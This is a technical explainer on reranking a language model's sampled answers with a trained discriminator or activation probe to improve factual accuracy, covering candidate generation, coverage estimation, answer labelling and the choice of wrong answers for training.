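# Reranking a language model's candidate answers with a trained discriminator to improve factual accuracy

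## What reranking is and why it might correct factual errors

Reranking is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A pretrained language model, the generator, produces a pool of candidate answers to one question. A separately trained model, the discriminator (many papers call it a verifier), takes the question and one candidate at a time and scores the candidate for correctness. The program then returns the candidate with the highest score. This might correct factual errors because, when a generator's top answer is wrong, the correct one is often among its other candidates. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, tested four models on Mintaka, a set of complex factual questions, and found that the top answer was often wrong while the correct one was among the top 10 to 40.

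Reranking predates today's language models. From about 2000, researchers in syntactic parsing, and soon in machine translation, had a system output its n best parses or translations and trained another model to reorder them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Collins and Koo from 2005 as an early example. Trained verifiers for large language models date from 2021, when Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each school maths problem, scored them all with a verifier and returned the top one (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). They acknowledge a 2020 storytelling system that ranked continuations by human preference, and a maths project running at the same time as theirs.

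### One question from start to finish

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers. Their discriminator was a probe, a small linear classifier that takes as input the generator's internal activations as it processes a question and an answer. They had trained the probe on answers to other questions, each labelled right or wrong. "Volvo Buses" was not among the sampled answers, so they added it by hand to see how the probe would score it.

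| Candidate | Correct | Generator probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (added by hand) | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Without reranking, the model answers BMW. Reranking the sampled answers by probe score returns Volvo, which the researchers' grading accepts as correct. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that Volvo's score is just 0.080, which as a probability would mean an 8% chance of being correct. But Volvo scored only slightly higher than BMW Group, and a slightly noisier probe could have selected that wrong answer instead.

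### How a generator assigns a probability to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the question and on the tokens already written. The generator probability of a whole answer is the product of these. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

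The generator probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a generator probability of 0.36. No token probability exceeds 1, so extra tokens can't raise the product and usually lower it, which puts long names at a disadvantage. A common correction takes the $n$th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. On the bus question, this raises Volvo from 0.012 to 0.110, but it also raises BMW Group from 0.001 to 0.114, and BMW stays first at 0.873.

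The usual baseline is the greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step but may not be the most likely answer overall. Suppose one first token has probability 0.5 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while another first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the more likely first token and produces an answer with probability 0.20, missing the answer with probability 0.36. Gekhman and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind even with short answers. Averaged over three models, greedy answers were right on 21.2% of their questions, and the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers was right on 22.3%. Most of the errors therefore come from the probabilities the model assigns to answers, rather than from greedy decoding missing the most probable one.

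### Why the likeliest answer can be false

Pretraining fits a language model's probabilities to text that people have written, and people repeat mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some humans answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. These figures date from the time of GPT-3 and are weak evidence about current systems, but pretraining still gives a high probability to a falsehood that many writers repeat.

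A model can store a rare fact and still fail to recall it when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model also answered stand-alone questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without step-by-step thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Errors on facts that the model has encoded but fails to recall are the ones a discriminator might correct.

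Reranking can't repair errors about other rare facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A third cause is that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" came out higher when the other option was written "U.S. of A." In open-ended answering, a right answer might have probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 under three wordings, for a total of 0.45, and still rank below a single wrong string with 0.30.

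*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings of the same answer cannot change a model's choice on a multiple-choice question when the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Such competition cannot explain the bus example either. BMW alone holds 0.761 of the probability, so all other strings together hold at most 0.239, and merging spellings could not put Volvo ahead. When competition between wordings is the only problem, adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings would fix it without a discriminator.

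### Producing an answer and judging one

A generator has to find its answer among all the strings it could write, while a discriminator is given one string and effectively makes a yes-or-no decision about it. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding et al., 2025) treats these as two distinct problems and shows that the same model can give conflicting answers to them. Gemma-2-2B ranks "fruit" as the most likely continuation of a sentence stating what kind of thing olives are, yet answers No when asked whether olives are fruit. Conversely, it answers Yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gives "mammal" a comparatively low probability as a continuation.

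Judging an answer is probably easier than writing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare judging to picking a name from a list instead of remembering it. They note that a verdict requires a choice among very few tokens, whereas writing an answer requires a series of choices, each adding to the difficulty. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When they showed it scores to judge, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

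If the model's verdicts on a true score and a false score are independent, it accepts only the true one 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Choosing at random in the remaining cases would bring its accuracy to 84%. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because choosing at random between the right answer and a single alternative is already correct 50% of the time. The researchers also supplied the false scores, and the generator's own mistakes are likely to be harder to reject.

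Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference between recalling answers and choosing them from options when they tested reverse questions, which ask for the entity that the source text mentions first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. When given multiple-choice options, the 13 models tested did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better.

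Kalai and colleagues give the comparison a mathematical form. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Test that classifier on a mixture, half valid statements and half errors drawn uniformly from $E$, and call its error rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

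$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, which they argue is small after pretraining. When errors far outnumber valid statements, the model therefore generates errors at least about twice as often as the classifier misjudges.

The theorem supports reranking less than it seems to, because it concerns errors drawn at random, while a discriminator has to deal with the errors to which the generator gives the highest probability. A threshold on generator probability would accept BMW. Asking the generator to judge the candidates may not help either. When Gekhman and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B judge the bus candidates one at a time, the probability of the reply "True" was 0.926 for Volvo, 0.941 for BMW and 0.980 for BMW Group. Volvo's score is far above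 the earlier 0.012, but both BMW answers still score higher.

### Coverage, selection accuracy and their product

Coverage is the share of questions whose candidate pool holds at least one correct answer. Papers also call it pass@k or oracle accuracy, since it is what a perfect selector would score. Selection accuracy is the share of those covered questions on which the discriminator picks a correct answer. A question comes out right only if both things happen, so

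$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

If coverage is 0.60 and selection accuracy is 0.70, then out of 100 questions, 60 have a correct answer in their candidate pool and the discriminator picks a correct one for 42, so final accuracy is 0.42. Of the 58 questions answered wrongly, 40 had no correct candidate, and for the other 18 the discriminator chose a wrong candidate over a correct one. The difference between coverage and final accuracy, here 0.18, is the selection gap. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call it the "generation-verification gap", but Davidson and colleagues use that name for the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them.

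Final accuracy is coverage (the share of questions with at least one correct candidate) multiplied by selection accuracy (the share of those questions on which the discriminator picks a correct candidate). If coverage is 60% and the greedy answer is right on 36% of the same questions, reranking improves accuracy only when selection accuracy is above 60%. At 55%, it would lower final accuracy to 33%. Enlarging the pool raises coverage but also admits more wrong candidates. If coverage rose from 60% to 75% while selection accuracy fell from 70% to 55%, final accuracy would fall from 42% to 41%.

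In the experiment that included the bus question, Gekhman and colleagues found that average coverage was 44.3% with 1,000 samples and final accuracy was 23.7% with the probe, which implies a selection accuracy of about 0.53. If the greedy answer is treated as a choice from the same pools, its selection accuracy is about 0.48.

Reranking can only return a correct answer if the generator has produced one. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" by far its highest score, but reranking could not have returned it because the generator never wrote it. On 9% of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the generator never produced it in 1,000 samples.

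The discriminator must also have information that the generator's ranking does not express. If its score only increases with $p(a \mid q)$, the candidates keep the same order and the most likely one is chosen again. A majority vote, which returns the most common answer among the samples, has nearly the same limitation, because an answer's frequency estimates its probability. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took votes over 32 samples from each of three models and gained very little. The right answer was often in the distribution, but its probability was too low to win a vote. Extra information can come from the generator's activations, as with the probe, or from outside the generator. For example, Salnikov and colleagues score candidates using the paths that connect them to the question's entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

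Researchers disagree about whether a generator holds much factual information that its answers don't express. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, judge their own answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and kept the answers that the models rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at every size, even though the largest model's answers were right 41% of the time. Their explanation is that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. But their judge was a prompted base model with no training for judging, and they measured the average accuracy of all the answers kept, not the accuracy of the single best one. The trained probe did improve accuracy, though by only 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding.

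Training experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest how both results could hold. They taught invented facts to eight open models and tested the models during training. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it, and with enough further exposure the difference mostly disappeared. If so, a generator's own knowledge can help reranking only with facts it has seen often enough to verify but not often enough to produce. Facts that change are a further hazard, because after the researchers replaced an answer in the training data, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

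## Producing the candidate answers

A good candidate pool contains a correct answer and few copies of the same wrong one. A program can search for the generator's most probable strings, sample from it at random, or ask it the question in several ways.

### Beam search

Beam search extends greedy decoding by keeping the $B$ most probable partial answers at each step, instead of one. It appends every token in the vocabulary to each of them, ranks the results by total log-probability and keeps the best $B$. Each step takes about $B$ times as much computation as a greedy step.

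Beam search returns $B$ different strings, but they often repeat the same answers. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, point out that most completions descend from a single high-probability partial answer. A pool might hold "New York City", "New York City." and "New York city" as separate candidates, although all three give the same answer.

Their remedy, diverse beam search, splits the beams into $G$ groups and penalises each group for repeating the choices of earlier ones. In its simplest form, group $g$ scores a possible next token $v$ as

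$$\text{score}_g(v) = \log p(v \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \lambda\, n_g(v),$$

where $n_g(v)$ is the number of times earlier groups chose $v$ at the same step and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose each group has one beam, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the two most likely first tokens are "BMW" at 0.70 and "Volvo" at 0.05. Their log-probabilities differ by $\ln(0.70/0.05) \approx 2.64$, and each earlier choice of "BMW" reduces this difference by 0.5. The first six groups therefore start with "BMW" and the seventh with "Volvo". When one first token is this much more likely than the next, getting a second answer takes many groups or a strong penalty.

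The groups can run in parallel, each starting slightly after the one before, so an answer of $T$ tokens takes $T + G$ steps, compared with $T \times G$ for separate searches run one after another. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well on most of their tasks, which were image captioning, translation and writing questions about images. Much higher values produced ungrammatical text. The penalty also applies to the token that ends the answer, so when answers are short and factual, it can push later groups into adding words that don't belong.

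*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) describes a simpler method, which penalises the lower-ranked continuations of each partial answer so that the search keeps continuations from more of the partial answers. Vijayakumar and colleagues report better results from dividing the beams into groups. For factual questions, Salnikov and colleagues used 200 beams in 20 groups with a penalty of 0.1, after finding that ordinary beam search gave too few distinct answers.

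### Sampling at a chosen temperature

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A temperature $\tau$ first replaces each probability $p_i$ with $p_i^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.988 and 0.012, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25.

Each additional answer takes little compute when answers are short, because the generator needs to process the prompt only once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) assumes this in its compute formula. With a 100-token prompt and five-token answers, the generator processes 105 tokens for one answer and 300 for 40 answers, or about three times as many.

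But many of the samples will be duplicates. In the bus example, where BMW had a probability of 0.761 and Volvo 0.012, about 30 of 40 samples at temperature 1 would be BMW. The chance of drawing Volvo at least once is $1 - (1 - 0.012)^{40}$, or 38%. With 200 samples it rises to 91%.

A higher temperature makes both rare answers and nonsense more likely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter model was 0.2 when it had one attempt at a programming problem and 0.8 when it had 100. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), 0.8 was too high for a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 100 attempts. Both results concern code and old models, so the numbers shouldn't be carried over to factual questions, but they show that the best temperature depends on the model and on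 $k$.

Raising the sampling temperature may add little variety to the candidate answers on factual questions. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model tuned on human preferences. All ten answers meant the same thing on 40% of questions at temperature 1 and on 38% at temperature 1.5.

Many programs also cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 0.95. This removes nonsense, but it can also remove plausible answers. If "BMW" has a probability of 0.96 as the first token, nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps only "BMW", and Volvo will never be sampled.

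### Varied prompts

Changing the prompt changes the distribution of answers, so it can produce answers that the old prompt would hardly ever produce, even with more samples. The best evidence comes from experiments that let the model reason before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers per question from three models, with reasoning switched on and off. They used two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, whose questions mostly ask for a single fact. Reasoning raised coverage for every model on both benchmarks, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified.

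Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified. More of it comes from related facts the model generates while reasoning. With reasoning off, putting a short list of those facts in the prompt recovered most of the gain in coverage. But a false fact in the reasoning makes a false final answer more likely.

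Small changes to the prompt's wording help less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" improved GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

Reasoning also adds many tokens. If each of the 40 samples above included 500 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the total would rise from 300 to about 20,300 tokens. When candidates come from separate prompts, their generator probabilities aren't comparable, so if a later step uses those probabilities, the program should rescore every candidate under one common prompt.

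### Merging duplicates and aliases

Before scoring the candidates, the program should merge those that give the same answer. Ignoring case, punctuation and leading articles is enough to match "New York City." with "new york city". Matching "NYC" as well requires a list of aliases, such as the alternative names in Wikidata, or a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing.

The probability of the merged answer is the sum over its set of wordings $W$:

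$$P(W \mid q) = \sum_{s \in W} p(s \mid q).$$

Each distinct string counts once, however often it was sampled. Its probability must include the probability of the token that ends the answer. Suppose the generator writes "New York" with probability 0.30, then either stops with probability 0.40 or adds "City" and stops with probability 0.60. The two complete answers have probabilities of 0.12 and 0.18, which total 0.30. Leaving out the end token would give 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, which counts "New York City" twice.

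The sum misses any wording that isn't in the pool. If the samples are drawn at temperature 1, the merged answer's share of them is another estimate of its probability. Its share of a beam list isn't, because the number of beams that hold an answer depends mainly on how many of its wordings survived the search. This weakens the majority vote over beams that Salnikov and colleagues use as a baseline.

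Failing to merge different wordings of the same answer biases the ranking. Ranking by probability favours answers with few paraphrases, as Holtzman and colleagues note. Ranking by a discriminator favours answers with many spellings, because each spelling gets another chance at a high score. If the scores had independent random errors, the highest score among five spellings would on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high. Errors on similar strings are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours the answer with the most spellings.

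Matching exact strings also rejects correct answers. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by rewarding correct answers to Natural Questions. Accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% when another language model judged correctness, but only to 32.1% when the reward required an exact match.

Merging too freely is just as harmful, since the discriminator can't separate a right answer from a wrong one once they are merged. "New York" may mean the state rather than the city, and a similarity measure can rate two different years as almost identical. The choice of rule matters a great deal. Liu found a single meaning for 40% of questions when comparing word pairs, and for 79% when comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

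### Estimating coverage

The obvious way to measure coverage at $k$ is to draw $k$ samples per question and count the questions with at least one correct answer, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number $n$ per question, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{coverage at } k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain only wrong answers. With $n = 10$, $c = 2$ and $k = 3$, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$.

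Chen and colleagues show that calculating $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$ directly from the success rate, $2/10$, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average. This is because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so random errors in the estimated success rate raise the estimated chance of failure on average.

Coverage for a benchmark is the average of the estimates for the individual questions. Pooling the counts first gives a wrong result. For three questions with 0, 2 and 9 correct answers out of 10 each, the estimates at $k = 3$ are 0, 0.53 and 1, which average 0.51. Pooling gives a success rate of 11/30, and therefore a coverage of 0.75.

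The formula assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to beams. For a beam list, one counts how often a correct answer appears among the first $k$ entries.

High coverage can also come from guessing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for this in mathematics by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Short factual answers include no reasoning to check. Ten samples will include the correct answer to nearly any yes-or-no question, so coverage is more informative on questions with many possible answers.

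### Reading a coverage curve and choosing k

A coverage curve plots coverage against $k$, usually with $k$ on a logarithmic scale. Brown and colleagues found that on maths and code, coverage often rises by a similar amount each time $k$ is multiplied by a fixed factor, and that $\exp(ak^b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data, describes most of their curves well. A curve that starts low and climbs steeply means the generator often produces correct answers but ranks them badly, so a discriminator could help. A flat curve means more samples won't help.

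Some curves are flat because the generator repeats the same wrong answer to a question. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such questions from those on which the wrong answers vary between samples, and finds that a model may consistently give a wrong answer even when the right one can be identified from its activations. Even if none of 1,000 samples is correct, the probability that a sample is correct could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

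The coverage curve alone shouldn't decide $k$. On the MATH benchmark, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Their selection methods, majority voting and reward models, improved much less, with the largest gain being from 40.5% to 41.4%.

A sensible way to choose $k$ is to draw perhaps 200 samples for each of a few hundred held-out questions, then plot coverage and final accuracy for $k$ = 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Final accuracy can stop rising, or fall, while coverage still grows, so the best $k$ is the smallest at which final accuracy levels off.

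### Whether post-training narrows the pool

Most generators in use have been post-trained. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning trains it to favour answers that raters preferred, and reinforcement learning rewards its own sampled answers when they succeed. If these stages concentrate probability on fewer answers, the candidate pool may leave out correct ones.

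Tuning reduces the variety of answers to factual questions, but by very different amounts across models. Liu sampled ten answers per question and found that all ten meant the same thing on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Other tuned models had far lower rates, including 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, so the effect depends on the training recipe.

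In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning at each stage of post-training. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at fine-tuning | Change at preference tuning | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
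| Think (reasons first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Fine-tuning reduced variety the most here, while preference tuning did so in Liu's stage-by-stage test of a different model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between their own versions to the training data, since the Think model learned from the outputs of only two other models. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning can also increase variety, depending on the model and the data.

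A model can lose variety without losing coverage, because some of the lost answers are wrong. Every Olmo version solved 94–97% of the GSM8K maths problems within 16 attempts, even though the tuned versions had lost most of their variety. The loss looks more harmful on TruthfulQA, where a majority vote did worse than the greedy answer for every version because the samples agreed on the misconception.

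Most direct tests of coverage before and after reinforcement learning concern reasoning. On maths, code and visual problems, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with few samples but base models did better with many, leading by about 9 points at 128 samples on one maths benchmark. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, most often saw the same pattern with 1,024 samples. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training on maths raised Qwen3-14B's coverage from 34% to 51%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher coverage at 256 samples when a teacher model helps with the hardest problems.

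Yang and colleagues measured coverage on factual questions and found no such crossing. After reinforcement learning, their models covered as many Natural Questions with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before. The trained models kept a lead up to 64 samples, but it had nearly disappeared by 256. Preference tuning on the same questions barely changed accuracy. But the starting models had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't show what the earlier stages had removed.

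Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours some solution strategies and suppresses others that different problems need, which may explain the difference. Recalling a single fact involves little strategy, so there is less to suppress. If that is right, reinforcement learning on factual questions mainly moves correct answers up the generator's ranking. Such a generator needs a smaller pool of candidates, but it also leaves a discriminator fewer errors to correct.

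## Labelling answers and choosing the wrong answers to train on

A discriminator learns from questions paired with answers that are labelled correct or wrong. If the labels are wrong, it learns to prefer wrong answers. It learns very little from wrong answers that are too easy to spot, even when every label is right.

### Matching strings

The easiest way to label an answer is by exact match, which compares it with a reference answer and its aliases, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. An answer that matches is nearly always correct, but a failed match is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, because no list contains every correct wording. When Gekhman and colleagues compared exact match with human labels, it accepted only 19–40% of correct answers, depending on the type of question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that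 exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones.

Labelling correct paraphrases of the reference answer as wrong does more harm than random labelling errors, because it teaches the discriminator to prefer the reference's wording.

Looser matching can mark wrong answers correct. In Feng and colleagues' test, accepting any answer that contained the reference reduced the number of correct answers rejected from 48 to 19, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026), a standard word-overlap method for TruthfulQA appeared to mark about half of the wrong answers correct. The researchers inferred this from implausibly high accuracy, without labelling answers by hand. With the word-overlap labels, four hallucination detectors had an AUROC of 0.46–0.59. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer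 gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same detectors reached 0.69–0.89 on TriviaQA with stricter labels.

### Asking a language model to compare

A language model can recognise correct wordings that no alias list contains. Gekhman and colleagues' judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model than their generators and from a different family. They prompted it to check, in a fixed order, whether the reference is the right type of entity, whether the answer is, and whether both refer to the same entity. They ran the judge only when exact match failed. Compared with human labels on 1,080 answers, this procedure missed almost no correct answers, and 91–100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

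Even a low rate of false acceptances matters because wrong answers are so numerous. Gekhman and colleagues had about 60 wrong answers for every correct one. At that ratio, a judge that accepts every correct answer and just 1% of wrong ones accepts about 0.6 wrong answers for each correct one, so about three in eight of its "correct" labels are wrong.

Feng and colleagues compared several graders on 384 hand-labelled answers from five question-answering systems. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and a perfect grader would score 0 in both columns.

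| Grader | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0 | 82.1 |
| Answer contains the reference | 5.8 | 28.4 |
| BEM, a model trained to match answers | 39.5 | 15.3 |
| Language model, correct-or-wrong verdict | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| FactForm | 7.3 | 8.2 |

FactForm, the researchers' own grader, accepts any answer that matches the reference and checks the others against Wikipedia passages. It retrieves these passages using only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards passages that seem to support it.

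Language-model judges tend to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted and accepted 3% of the answers that the raters rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were right but less specific than the reference. Newer judges do well overall. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of answers.

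Judges can also disregard the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with other entities and told judges to grade against the replacements. With random replacements on science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 35.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible replacements more closely resemble facts that have changed since the judge was trained, and with those Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 69.1%. Judges that reason before answering were much less affected.

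Some judges can also leave an answer undecided. For the earlier graders that Feng and colleagues tested, 79–89% of undecided answers were correct, so discarding them would remove mostly correct answers.

### Human graders

People can look facts up, which lets them catch errors in the reference itself. Feng and colleagues had two annotators check each of 400 answers without seeing the reference. The annotators disagreed on 44 answers, which a third annotator settled. Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong in the dataset were factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled correct were not. Checking tens of thousands of answers this way is too expensive, so human effort is best spent auditing a sample of the automatic labels.

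A candidate that includes reasoning can reach the correct answer through a false argument. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had GPT-4 check Llama-2 7B's solutions to yes-or-no questions and found valid reasoning in only 19% of those with the correct answer. Training a verifier on more valid reasoning made it better at choosing valid reasoning but hardly changed how often it chose correct answers. Labelling the final answer is therefore probably enough for short factual answers.

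### Easy and hard wrong answers

Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Suppose every wrong answer in the training set is like "Banana". The discriminator can then separate right from wrong by learning that a capital must be a city. With the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the training signal for an answer's score $s$ (before conversion to a probability) is

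$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - y,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the answer is correct and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once the discriminator gives "Banana" a probability of 0.01, the signal from that example is only 0.01, and there is almost nothing left to push it towards learning which city is the capital. A generator's candidates will be Paris, London and Lyon, all of them cities, and the discriminator has no basis for choosing among them. A validation set full of bananas would show near-perfect accuracy and hide the problem.

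Random wrong answers are easy to produce, and *KEPR* (2023) used them to train a ranker for commonsense questions. People can write wrong answers that are harder to spot. For the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that a passage doesn't answer and picked plausible wrong answers from the passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) reports that the best system scored 15.4 points lower on these questions than on automatically generated ones. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the crowdworkers' picks.

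The generator's own mistakes are usually the best wrong answers to train on. They take little extra work to collect, because sampling already produces them, and they are the errors that the discriminator will have to detect. Gekhman and colleagues add that a generator usually assigns a low probability to invented wrong answers, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect how probable an answer is instead of whether it is true.

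Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, used a generator's mistakes to train an encoder that measures whether two answers state the same fact. Each training example had two correct answers and one wrong answer to the same question. All three shared a topic and often a sentence structure, so the encoder had to tell them apart by the fact they stated. They then used disagreement among samples to flag unreliable answers. With the new encoder, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing one. The encoder also differed from earlier ones in other ways, so the choice of wrong answers may explain only part of the gain.

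Adjusting a classifier's scores after training doesn't make up for easy training examples. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a passage answers a question. One version was trained on passages that discuss the subject without giving the answer, and the other on the same questions with those passages deleted. They then calibrated both on the same realistic examples. On SQuAD 2.0 with Gemma-2-9B, the first version had an AUROC of 0.934 and the second 0.904. Rescaling can't close this gap because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The advantage varied with the type of classifier and the layer it read.

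Invented errors can work if they are realistic. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained on errors that a language model had planted in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and may not carry over to errors from another source. A discriminator trained on invented errors should therefore still be tested on the generator's real errors.

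### Why "written by a human" is the wrong label

Labelling all reference answers correct and all generated answers wrong mislabels the generated answers that are correct. It also lets the discriminator separate the two classes by recognising machine-written text, which is useless for reranking because the generator wrote all the candidates.

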